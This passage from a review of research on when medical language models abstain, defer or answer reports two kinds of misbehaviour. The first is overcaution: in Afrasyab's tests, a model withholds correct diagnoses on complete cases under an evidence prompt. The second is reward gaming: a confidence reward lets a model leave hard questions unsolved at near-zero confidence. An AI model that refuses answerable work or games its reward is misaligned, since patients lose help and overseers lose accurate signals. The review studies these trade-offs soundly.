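This reward gives a model little incentive to improve on hard questions. A model that reports its true probability p of being right earns p² on average. Improving from 0 to 10% correct adds only 0.01 points, while improving from 80 to 90% adds 0.17. A model can therefore leave hard questions unsolved, report a confidence near zero and lose almost nothing. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration. With twice the weight, the average becomes p + p², and improving from 0 to 10% adds 0.11 points.

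They propose this as a remedy for collapse, since a model that must always answer can't learn to stop. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy also rose. But they read the model's confidence from its internal activations and didn't test whether it would state the same figure in words. They also tested only short factual questions.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared confidence training with Reinforced Hesitation on MATH. They trained a model with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* and applied the matching confidence threshold for each penalty. At a penalty of 1, the two methods scored within 1.5 points of each other per 100 questions. At a penalty of 10, both models answered just under 3% of the questions incorrectly, but the confidence model answered 43% correctly and the Reinforced Hesitation model answered 63% correctly. Many of the confidence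 model's correct answers had a stated confidence just below the threshold of 0.91. A model trained for a specific penalty looks better for a service with one known, high penalty, while a confidence model seems more practical when the stakes vary.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

All of these methods assume that the question has an answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions that can't be answered as posed, for instance because a condition is missing. It first learned from 4,600 worked examples and then from reinforcement learning on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

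| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with what is missing | −1 | 1 |

If the parent who left out the child's weight asked this model for a dose, the model would earn 0.3 for answering "I don't know" and the remaining 0.7 for explaining that the dose depends on the weight. A small judge model decides whether the explanation matches a reference.

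On unanswerable questions, the model abstained 68% of the time, up from 9%, and identified what was missing 55% of the time, up from under 1%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, abstained on 52% of these questions and identified what was missing on 47%. On answerable questions, the trained model's accuracy rose from 49% to 57%, and its needless abstentions rose from 19% to 20%.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, but their comparison with the untrained model favors the method. When they trained the model without unanswerable questions, accuracy reached 67.5% and needless abstentions fell to 0.5%. Compared with that version, the model trained to abstain gave about 10 fewer correct answers per 100 answerable questions. Without the −1 penalty for needless abstention, accuracy fell to 46% and the model declined 36% of answerable questions.

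Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 59 points on the main test, which drew on the same collections as the training data, but by only 10 and 9 points on two benchmarks the model had not seen. The model may have partly learned what altered or incomplete questions in the training collections tend to look like.

The reward also doesn't encourage a model to abstain when a question is answerable but the model doesn't know the answer. A wild guess then scores at least 0 and an honest "I don't know" scores −1, so guessing is always the better choice, as it is under right-or-wrong grading. The calculation changes if the question might be unanswerable. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if an answer exists, and can give a sound explanation if none does. It should then abstain only when the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. A pharmacy chatbot trained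 this way might ask for a child's weight when it is missing, but still invent the strength of an unfamiliar syrup.

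## How often medical models abstain when they should

Medical models usually answer when they should abstain, at least on the tests researchers have built so far. Handler and colleagues deleted the correct option from 495 medical exam questions and told five frontier models to abstain if no option was appropriate. On average, the models chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. In other studies, results range from models that never abstained to one that abstained on 71% of the altered questions. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers made the questions unanswerable and how they worded the option to abstain.

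### Making a question unanswerable

Exam questions have a correct answer, so researchers have to change them to test whether a model abstains when it should. Suppose a question is how much of the standard syrup to give an 18 kg child, and the options are 5, 7.5, 10 and 15 mL. A researcher could, for example, delete the correct option, 7.5 mL, delete the child's weight, or hide the question and show only the four doses.

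Deleting the correct option tests whether a model will reject a list of wrong answers. This isn't quite abstention for lack of evidence, because the question still contains everything needed to work out the dose, and a model that could write its own answer should write "7.5 mL".

The method gives misleading results if one of the remaining options is acceptable. For a 16 kg child, 5 mL gives 10 mg per kilogram and 7.5 mL gives 15, both within the recommended range. If a researcher deletes 7.5 mL, a pharmacist could still reasonably choose 5 mL. Questions about the "most appropriate next step" carry the same risk, since the second-best step may also be sensible.

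A clinician can check whether the remaining options are wrong once the correct answer is removed. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced correct answers with "None of the other answers", had a clinical expert review every question, and kept the 68 that passed. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* gives the example of a newborn with an inward-turning foot, which usually corrects itself, where the deleted answer was "Reassurance". The accuracy of four standard models still fell by 27 to 38 percentage points on the checked questions, so badly altered questions can't be the whole explanation. Handler and colleagues describe no such review of their questions, and some of their "wrong" options may have been defensible.

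Deleting a patient detail from an exam question is closer to clinical practice, where patients often leave things out, but it is a misleading test of abstention when the remaining details are enough to answer. If the question omits a child's weight but still gives an age of six, a pharmacist can use the age instead. The correct option also stays on the list, so a model can guess it, and a grader using the original answer key will mark an abstention as wrong.

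Even when the whole question is hidden, the options can still reveal the answer. In *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), some large models got more than half the answers right without seeing the questions. With an error penalty of 1, such a model should answer rather than abstain. Hiding the question is therefore a fair test of abstention only if the correct option is removed too.

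Physicians can also write cases that push a model towards a bad decision. In one case used by Handler and colleagues, a five-year-old has a fever, sharp pain in the lower right abdomen and other signs of appendicitis, and the user asks for discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The evidence for referring the child to a surgeon is strong, so a model that writes the notes has failed to object to an unsafe plan, which is a different fault from answering without enough information. Researchers can also ask about something missing from a patient's record, but this mainly tests document-based systems.

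### When the correct option is missing

Handler and colleagues mixed the altered questions with an equal number of intact ones and didn't tell the models which were which. On the altered questions from MedQA, the US licensing exam set, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained most often (45%) and Claude Opus 4.7 least often (19%). Each model's rate on AfriMed-QA, whose questions come from more than 60 African medical schools, was within four percentage points of its MedQA rate, so familiarity with US exam questions probably doesn't explain the results. A stricter prompt made every model abstain more often, but the models still made many wrong choices.

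Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, show how much the wording of the abstain option matters. They tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and *JAMA* Clinical Challenges, the journal's series of difficult real cases, and replaced the correct answer with one of three abstain options. On the *JAMA* cases, with three wrong answers left, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" about 25% and "I need assistance" about 20%. Choosing at random among the four options would mean abstaining 25% of the time.

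Guo and colleagues suspect that models avoid abstaining when the wording gives them less authority. Part of the drop has a simpler explanation. If a model can identify the right next step but it isn't listed, "None of the Above" is a truthful answer and "I don't know" isn't. Even so, either answer is better than choosing a treatment the model can identify as wrong.

More wrong options also made abstention less common. With each wrong option that Guo and colleagues added to the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell three to four times as much as its accuracy on the intact questions. A longer list of plausible diagnoses seems mostly to give the model more chances to pick a wrong one, when it should make the model more careful.

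Guo and colleagues then offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together, and told the models to choose "I don't know" if they weren't certain enough to make a diagnosis. On average, the models chose it on 5 to 9% of questions and a wrong answer on 52 to 71%, depending on the question set. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Adding the option raised GPT-5.2's wrong answers by three percentage points on the *JAMA* cases but lowered them by two on MedQA.

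The paper calls the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate the "humility deficit", and finds that it generally grows with model size. The smallest models have a small gap because they do little better than chance even when the correct answer is present, so the trend does not show that larger models abstain less. GPT-5.2 also abstained more than the older GPT-4o on the *JAMA* cases when the option was "None of the Above" (50% against 30%).

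Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) report a bleaker result in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*. Their benchmark, MedQAbstain, removes the correct answer from standard medical questions and adds the option "I abstain", which the prompt presents as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. They varied the complexity of the wrong options and the form of the input, and asked the models how confident they were. State-of-the-art models rarely abstained in any of these settings, even when the question was hidden. Stating the clinical stakes didn't fix this, much as stating a larger penalty had little effect in the earlier prompt experiments.

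### When a key clue is missing

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed information about the patient instead. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses about 1,000 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one most needed to find the answer, and rewrote the question without it. The researchers then tested models on the complete and altered questions, with and without an abstain option.

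The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction. This method uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off, then lists every option that passes it, so that the list contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. A list of one option means the model is confident, and a long list means it is unsure.

These are some of the results on MedQA when the models answered directly, without worked examples. The last two columns come from the runs with no abstain option.

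| Model | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, clue removed | Correct, complete question | Correct, clue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 49% | 54% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13% | 21% | 61% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 4% | 71% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 1% | 3% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 69% |

Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 49% of the altered questions, which were missing a clue. This makes it look like the most careful model, but it also abstained on 38% of the complete questions, so the missing clue accounts for only 11 percentage points. Adding the abstain option also reduced its correct answers by 16 per 100 complete questions. When prompted to reason step by step, it abstained on 71% of the altered questions and 60% of the complete ones.

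Larger models didn't reliably abstain more. With a clue removed, the five Qwen2.5 models, ordered by size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on 9%, 12%, 27%, 49% and 21% of questions. Machcha and colleagues describe the effects of step-by-step reasoning and worked examples as negligible, which is true of the typical model, but some models changed a lot. Worked examples raised Qwen3-8B's abstention from 13% to 29% and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 49% to 22%.

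The paper's main claim is that offering an abstain option increases uncertainty and abstention far more than removing a clue does. Part of this effect comes from the set-up, because a model can't abstain without an option to do so, and an extra option leaves room for a longer list. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4.1-nano's average list on MedQA grew from 5 options to 6 because it contained every option both times.

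GPT-4.1, the most accurate model in the test, doesn't fit the claim. When it answered directly, adding the abstain option barely lengthened its average list (from 1.9 options to 2.0), while removing a clue lengthened it to 2.7. Its probabilities changed when information was missing, but it never abstained. This resembles the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found between models' stated confidence and their decisions. As Machcha and colleagues suggest, a service could use the list's length to decide when to withhold an answer, instead of relying on the model to abstain.

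Annotators also checked a sample of the altered questions to see whether a clinician would abstain. They judged abstention appropriate in 38 of 49 cases and thought a clinician could reasonably answer the other 11. The Qwen models in this check abstained in 5 of the 38 and 2 of the 11. That gives a precision of 71% (5 of 7 abstentions were appropriate) and a recall of 13% (5 of 38).

Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should. The second claim is well supported, but the first is doubtful. Abstention was appropriate in 78% of the sample, so on average 78% of a model's abstentions would be appropriate even if it abstained at random. Abstention was also more common where a clinician could answer (18%) than where a clinician would abstain (13%). With only seven abstentions, this difference could be due to chance, but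 there is no sign that the abstentions were well chosen.

### Why the rates disagree

| Test | What is missing | How the model can abstain | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues, five frontier models | Correct option | Leave the choice blank | 19–45% on MedQA |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Correct option | "None of the Above" | About 50% on *JAMA* cases |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Correct option | "I don't know" | 25% on *JAMA* cases |
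| MedQAbstain, state-of-the-art models | Correct option | "I abstain", with a safety warning | Rare |
| MedAbstain, GPT-4.1 | Key clue | Abstain option | 0% |
| MedAbstain, open models | Key clue | Abstain option | Under 1% to 71% |

The biggest difference is whether a guess can be right. Every answer is wrong when the correct option is removed, but GPT-4.1 got 69% of the MedAbstain questions right when a clue was missing. Abstaining on all of them would improve its score only if the error penalty were above about 2.2, and the MedAbstain prompt stated no penalty. That prompt also told the models that only one option was correct and asked them to try their best to select it, whereas Handler and colleagues' prompt invited models to abstain if no option fitted.

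GPT-4.1 never abstained, which is sensible on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers but would be a poor way to treat patients. A clinician who lacks the information missing from the question can ask for it or order a test, so the annotators had good reason to prefer abstention even when the best guess is usually right. The lack of a penalty may not fully explain why GPT-4.1 always answered, since the 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested on complete MedQA questions never abstained even at a stated penalty of 100.

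The wording of the abstention option probably explains some of the gap between MedQAbstain and the other tests with a deleted option. "I abstain" is closer to "I don't know" than to "None of the Above", and GPT-5.2's abstention rate halved between those two. The choice of models also matters, because Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.7 under the same instructions.

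### From exam options to free-text advice

Patients don't usually ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, so Handler and colleagues also tested the same five models on free-text questions. They took 861 from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and 191 from HealthBench Professional that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows the share of replies in which the model committed to an answer too soon.

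| Model | MedQA, correct option missing | HealthBench | Provocative questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 45% | 91% |

The HealthBench error rates are much lower partly because 250 of the 861 questions contained enough context to answer, so a direct reply to those couldn't count as an error. Leaving them out raises the average error rate from 30% to about 42%. Among the questions that lacked context, the average was 81% on the 181 that showed no sign of danger, even higher than on the exam questions, and only 19% on the 180 that might be urgent. The models seem to detect danger much more reliably than missing information, and a multiple-choice test with a deleted option can't measure that difference.

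The 81% may overstate the problem. The prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response, and on these questions any direct answer without an attempt to clarify counted as premature. For example, when a patient described recurrent hand tremors with almost no context, Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care. It earned 8% of the available points, though the patient's description may have supported some of its reply. GPT-5.4, the main grader, also had the lowest rate on HealthBench, although a second judge model agreed with its grades fairly well.

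The models rarely over-abstained in free text. On the questions with enough context, they asked for clarification or told the user to seek care 3.5% of the time on average.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models in these studies, and both have since been replaced, so the rates may be out of date. Model rankings also changed between tests, which is a more lasting reason for caution about exam results. Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five models on MedQA but the best on the provocative questions. A hospital choosing by MedQA result would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered too soon on HealthBench more often than three of the other four.

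## What a deferral option changes in clinical answers, and what it costs

Medical models often answer without enough information. Telling them to check what is missing first makes them more cautious, but it also makes some of them withhold diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested such an instruction on Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered the same 300 cases twice, which gave 1,200 pairs of answers. Half the cases were real questions from physicians, nearly all with clinical details removed or made vaguer. Another 54 were HealthBench conversations, mostly short of context. The other 96 were diagnostic cases from MedRBench, a public collection, some complete and some without their test results.

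The standard prompt asked only for an accurate and safe answer. The second prompt, called the evidence prompt here, told the model to list what evidence it had and what it lacked, judge whether it had enough, and avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if it didn't. Given the parent's question about syrup, a model that followed this prompt would list the fever and the strength of the syrup as known and the child's weight and age as missing, then ask for the weight instead of naming a dose.

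The main outcome was unsafe overconfidence, meaning a definitive diagnosis or plan given despite insufficient or contradictory information. A judge model, GPT-5.4-nano, graded every answer.

| | Standard prompt | Evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe overconfidence | 49.3% | 24.7% |
| Potentially harmful treatment advice | 13.2% | 3.3% |
| Next step in line with guidelines | 43% | 74% |
| Asks for missing information | 11% | 64% |
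| Identifies the evidence removed from the case | 8% | 19% |
| Median length | 143 words | 186 words |

The evidence prompt turned 348 unsafe answers into safe ones and 52 safe answers into unsafe ones. Afrasyab read a sample of the answers that had become safe and found that most asked for particular tests, history or examination findings, or explicitly declined to diagnose, rather than just becoming vaguer.

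The models were worse at asking for the missing evidence. About 750 of the 1,200 pairs came from cases with details or test results removed. Even if every successful identification came from those pairs, the models named the removed evidence in only 31% of them. Some of their other questions may have been just as useful, but this table doesn't show the burden on a patient who has to answer three questions about the wrong symptom.

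### Headings or permission to abstain

The evidence prompt made the models write under four headings, such as "evidence missing", and a judge model might reward the headings regardless of what was written under them. Afrasyab tested for this with two control prompts that used the same headings. All four models answered 120 of the cases with each prompt.

| Prompt | Headings | Instruction | Unsafe overconfidence |
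|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | Answer accurately and safely | 46.7% |
| Neutral control | Yes | State whether the information is sufficient, then answer | 37.7% |
| Evidence prompt | Yes | Avoid a definitive answer if the information is insufficient | 22.9% |
| Forced answer | Yes | Commit to a definitive answer | 79.8% |

Rates ranged from 23% to 80% with the same headings, so the judge's decisions depended on more than the headings. Moving from the standard prompt to the neutral control cut unsafe overconfidence by 9.0 percentage points, and the instruction to abstain cut it by another 14.8 points. The 9.0-point drop wasn't due to layout alone, because the neutral control also prompted the model to consider whether it had enough information.

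The forced-answer prompt raised unsafe overconfidence by 42 points over the neutral control, and the judge found potentially harmful treatment advice in 31% of the answers. Few developers would tell a medical chatbot to "always commit to a diagnosis", but asking for clear, direct answers could push a model some way in that direction.

The evidence prompt was also fairly robust to rewording. On 80 cases answered by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the original prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 29.4 points, and two paraphrases cut it by 29.4 and 28.1 points. By contrast, rewording the scoring rule greatly changed how often Moon's small models abstained. A concrete procedure may be easier for a model to follow than a numerical threshold, though the difference in models could also explain why the evidence prompt was more robust.

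### Correct diagnoses lost

The main outcome counts an abstention as safe even when the model could have answered, so it can't detect over-abstention. To measure it, Afrasyab compared 330 pairs of answers to complete diagnostic cases with a known diagnosis. With the evidence prompt, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% and abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

The cost differed enormously between models. The last column is in percentage points.

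| Model | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, evidence prompt | Change in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 |

The deferral option reduced unsafe answers most for Claude Opus 4.8, with a modest loss of correct diagnoses. Grok 4.3's answers were already cautious, so there was little room to reduce unsafe ones, and it still lost 10 correct diagnoses per 100. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75% correct to 17% and declined to answer 82% of the cases that contained all the information needed for a diagnosis.

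The average loss of 30 points does not represent any of these models. If each model counted equally, the average would be about 19 points, so more than two-fifths of the 330 pairs must have come from Gemini. A hospital that read only the average would wrongly reject the prompt for GPT-5.5 and might accept it for Gemini.

### How many answers were really unsafe

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the grader. Afrasyab had a second judge model from another company, Claude Sonnet 5, grade the same answers with the same instructions, and the measured reduction in unsafe overconfidence fell from 24.7 points to 13.1. Of the 3,534 answers both judges graded, including an extra set of cases with contradictory findings, 1,147 were flagged only by the first judge and 15 only by the second.

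The judges disagreed most about Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the first judge flagged 54 percentage points more often than the second did. This may be why Afrasyab calls Gemini's safety gain small, although by the first judge's grades it was 30 points, the second largest of the four.

Physicians agreed with the second judge. Three of them graded 120 answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. By majority vote, they rated 6.7% unsafe, while the first judge had flagged 44%. In another set, two physicians reviewed 46 answers on which the judges disagreed, and they agreed with the second judge every time. Afrasyab excluded the third physician's grades from that set because they looked unreliable. That physician had rated 88% of the answers unsafe, up from 6% in the first set, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of the 90 answers.

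Because the physicians judged so few answers unsafe, Afrasyab assembled a third set with more answers to incomplete cases and forced-answer prompts. Even there, the majority found only 6 unsafe answers among the 66 they could judge. The first judge flagged all six, but also 45% of the safe ones. It seems to rarely miss an unsafe answer, though six cases are too few to be sure.

The first judge called 64% of the standard answers to complete cases unsafe, another sign of over-flagging, since those cases contained enough evidence for a diagnosis. The definition of "unsafe" may be part of the problem. In one place, Afrasyab describes an unsafe answer as one that neither states uncertainty nor asks for missing information, but in another, an answer that omits just one of these is also unsafe. A reply that admits doubt but asks nothing is therefore unsafe only under the second definition.

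The evidence prompt quite likely reduces overconfidence, since both judges agreed on the direction. But the true reduction is probably well below 25 points, because if clinicians consider only about 7% of answers unsafe, there is little room for a fall that large.

The downside of deferral is uncertain too. A single judge model decided which diagnoses were correct, and no clinician has checked its grades. Most of the gaps in the cases are artificial, and some answers were cut short or malformed, including about a fifth of those in one of the physicians' sets. The study's only author founded the consultancy that paid for it.

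### When the missing detail doesn't matter

Almost every patient record lacks something, so a model that abstains whenever it can name a missing fact will abstain far too often. It should also check whether that fact could change the answer. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 16 clinical scoring systems, for which a physician can work out exactly when the available information is enough.

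One clinical score estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A past stroke adds 2 points, and heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over add 1 each. A total of 2 or more means high risk. A patient who has had a stroke is at high risk at any age, so a model that declines to answer because the age is missing is over-abstaining. But if the age is missing for a patient whose only known risk factor is high blood pressure, the score could be 1 or 2, and a model should answer that it can't tell.

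Watanabe and colleagues gave such cases to eight models, using only the scoring systems that each model could explain correctly. These are the average shares of correct replies, calculated from the results for each model:

| Prompt | Missing details can't change the answer | Missing details could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Give a judgement | 88.4% | 45.0% |
| Reason step by step | 89.8% | 55.9% |
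| Reason step by step and decline when uncertain | 85.5% | 64.5% |

Encouraging the models to decline helped when they should have declined and did some harm when they should have answered. This supports the trade-off finding without depending on how a judge model rates overconfidence. The average harm was much smaller than in Afrasyab's test, perhaps because checking a points total is easier than deciding whether a diagnosis is secure.

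The paper's conclusion that fewer premature judgements inevitably mean more needless abstentions seems too strong. Compared with step-by-step reasoning alone, encouraging models to decline lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score on the answerable cases from 81% to 62% and DeepSeek-R1's from 84% to 72%. But Gemini 3 Pro got all of those cases right with every prompt, and its score on the unanswerable cases rose from 43% with the plain prompt to 67% with the most cautious one.

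When the models reasoned step by step, 82% of their errors came from filling in a missing detail with a plausible value and then reaching a firm conclusion. For example, a chatbot might assume that a child weighs 18 kg and recommend a dose. It might be better to instruct the model to try the extreme values of each missing detail and decline only if the answer changes. It would then decline if a parent left out the child's weight, which changes the dose, but not if the parent left out only the child's temperature.

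### Asking or deferring

A cautious model still has to choose between asking the patient another question and passing the case to a clinician. Yang and Wu, who objected to a single "abstain" label, gave models both options in the same study. They showed the models 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the available evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients, for a total of 200 evidence states. In each state, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer. If it asked, it picked a question from a list, received the answer from the patient's record and then had to diagnose or defer.

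At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. These are the shares of each first action:

| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21% | 25.5% |

A clinic's referrals would rise seventeenfold if it switched from Gemini to GPT under the same instructions. The study can't show which model was right, because nobody has labelled the best action for each state. Yang and Wu turned off GPT's reasoning but left the other two models at their providers' default settings, which may explain some of the difference.

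For Qwen alone, they compared the three options with a simpler choice between diagnosing and abstaining. These are the final outcomes over the 200 states:

| Qwen's options | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 |

With the extra options, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 correct ones. It also made at least 12 new errors in states where it had previously been right or abstained, so total errors fell only from 32 to 30. With an error penalty of L, the score is 105 − 32L without the extra options and 78 − 30L with them. The three-option version scores higher only if L is above 13.5, and that threshold depends on a difference of two errors that could easily be chance.

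Asking didn't help much because Qwen was poor at choosing questions. Yang and Wu compared each fact it asked for with one picked at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis more often after receiving the fact it had chosen (68% against 57% of the time), but its diagnoses were no more accurate (65% against 67% correct). When the chosen and random facts differed, the chosen one led to a better outcome in 16 states, a worse one in 16 and an equally good one in 49.

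Qwen also asked for more information in 25 of the 50 states where it already had the full record. Its wrong diagnoses in those 50 states fell from 9 to 2, but this isn't a clear gain, because half of the states ended with a question nobody could answer. In a real clinic, some of those questions might have led to a useful test. The study's fixed list and limit of one question make asking look less useful than it could be, but they don't explain why the model's own choices did no better than random ones.

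### When the evidence prompt is a net gain

Whether the evidence prompt is worthwhile depends on how many questions the model could have answered safely and how harmful an unsafe answer is. Let q be the share of questions that are answerable. On the unanswerable ones, suppose the prompt reduces the rate of unsafe answers by R. On the answerable ones, suppose it reduces the rate of correct answers by c and the rate of wrong ones by w. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an unsafe or wrong one loses L and a deferral is free, the average gain per question is

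(1 − q)RL + q(wL − c)

The prompt breaks even when

L = qc / [(1 − q)R + qw]

Suppose a service receives 100 questions, of which 80 are answerable. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Afrasyab's figures show the prompt reducing unsafe answers to unanswerable questions by 30 percentage points (R = 0.30) and correct answers to answerable ones by 58 points (c = 0.58). If every reply that was neither correct nor an abstention was wrong, wrong diagnoses on complete cases fell from about 7% to 1% (w = 0.06). The prompt then prevents 6 unsafe answers to the 20 unanswerable questions and about 5 wrong answers to the other 80, but it loses 46 correct answers. It is worth using only if preventing one unsafe or wrong answer matters more than keeping 4.3 correct ones (L > 4.3).

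For GPT-5.5, R is 0.193 and c is 0.02. The published figures don't include w, so the calculation uses 0, which slightly understates the benefit. The prompt prevents about 4 unsafe answers and loses fewer than 2 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if L is above 0.4.

The table shows the break-even penalty for other mixes of questions. It also shows the result with R halved, because the second judge found about half the reduction the first did.

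| Answerable questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, R halved | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash, R halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |

For GPT-5.5, the prompt looks worth using in almost any medical setting. Even if only a fifth of the reduction were real, it would be worth using at a penalty of about 2 when 80% of questions are answerable. For Gemini, it is worth using only when mistakes are very harmful or most questions lack the information needed to answer them.

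The share of answerable questions varies a lot between services. A tool that reads complete hospital records will probably get mostly answerable questions, while a public chatbot gets many short messages that leave out important details. In the HealthBench questions that Handler and colleagues used, only 250 of 861 had enough context. With that mix, Gemini would break even at a penalty of about 0.7. The sample overrepresents difficult conversations, so the share of questions with enough context is likely to be higher in everyday use.

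With a penalty of 9, which might suit a question about a drug dose, even Gemini appears to benefit from the prompt in the table, but only because the calculation deducts no points for deferrals. When 80% of questions are answerable, the prompt gains Gemini about 51 points per 100 questions and produces about 57 extra deferrals. Deducting 1 point per extra deferral for delay and clinicians' time would turn that gain into a loss of about 6 points. GPT-5.5 would make only five or six extra deferrals and still gain about 28 points after the same deduction.

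Deferring can be dangerous in medicine because patients also come to harm when nobody acts. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. Following a model's advice carried that risk in 3 to 25% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Deferring isn't the same as doing nothing if a clinician takes over promptly. But these doctors had already passed the question on, and a model that passed it back would leave the patient waiting.

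The calculation also assigns the same harm to every unsafe answer, although some will be correct, as most of GPT-4.1's answers were when exam questions lacked a key clue. L therefore has to be the average harm from answering on too little evidence, which is lower than the harm from a definitely wrong answer.

### What clinicians do when a model defers

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians or patients to the same language model with or without the option to defer. The closest experiment used an older kind of AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination.

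The clinicians first treated three patients unaided. They then treated six more with a classifier that scored the likelihood of each condition. One randomly chosen group saw every score. For the other group, the researchers hid the scores they knew to be mostly wrong and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. These are the results for the conditions where the classifier was mostly wrong:

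| | No AI | AI shows every score | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores misled the clinicians. Hiding those scores stopped the unnecessary treatment, but the clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they did unaided. After the unaided cases, clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that the model could defer whether or not it had predicted the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or gave more weight to the conditions whose scores they could see. A chatbot that discusses two possible diagnoses in detail and defers on a third could have the same effect.

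The evidence for undertreatment is decent but not conclusive. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main outcome, recovered almost completely, to 62% compared with 63% unaided. Missed treatments also rose mostly among clinicians who had never used such tools in their work, from 30% to 43%. They rose by only 2 percentage points among those who had, so training might prevent much of the problem. However, the experienced group was small and differed in other ways, such as having fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

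The researchers also gave deferral an unrealistic advantage by using the true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. A real system has to rely on its own confidence, so it would show some wrong scores and withhold more of the correct ones. Seeing correct scores raised the clinicians' accuracy from 76% to over 80%.

Researchers have tested language models with doctors and patients but haven't varied whether the model defers. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM study randomly varied whether 101 physicians could use AI, and those with access wrote better management plans. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI (2025)* describes consultations with patient actors in which a physician had to edit and approve the model's notes and its message to the patient. The clinicians in the comparison groups worked under the same restrictions as the model, so the results don't show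 what the restrictions changed. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI (2026)*, the model's first-choice diagnosis matched the final one for 56% of 98 real patients at a primary care clinic.

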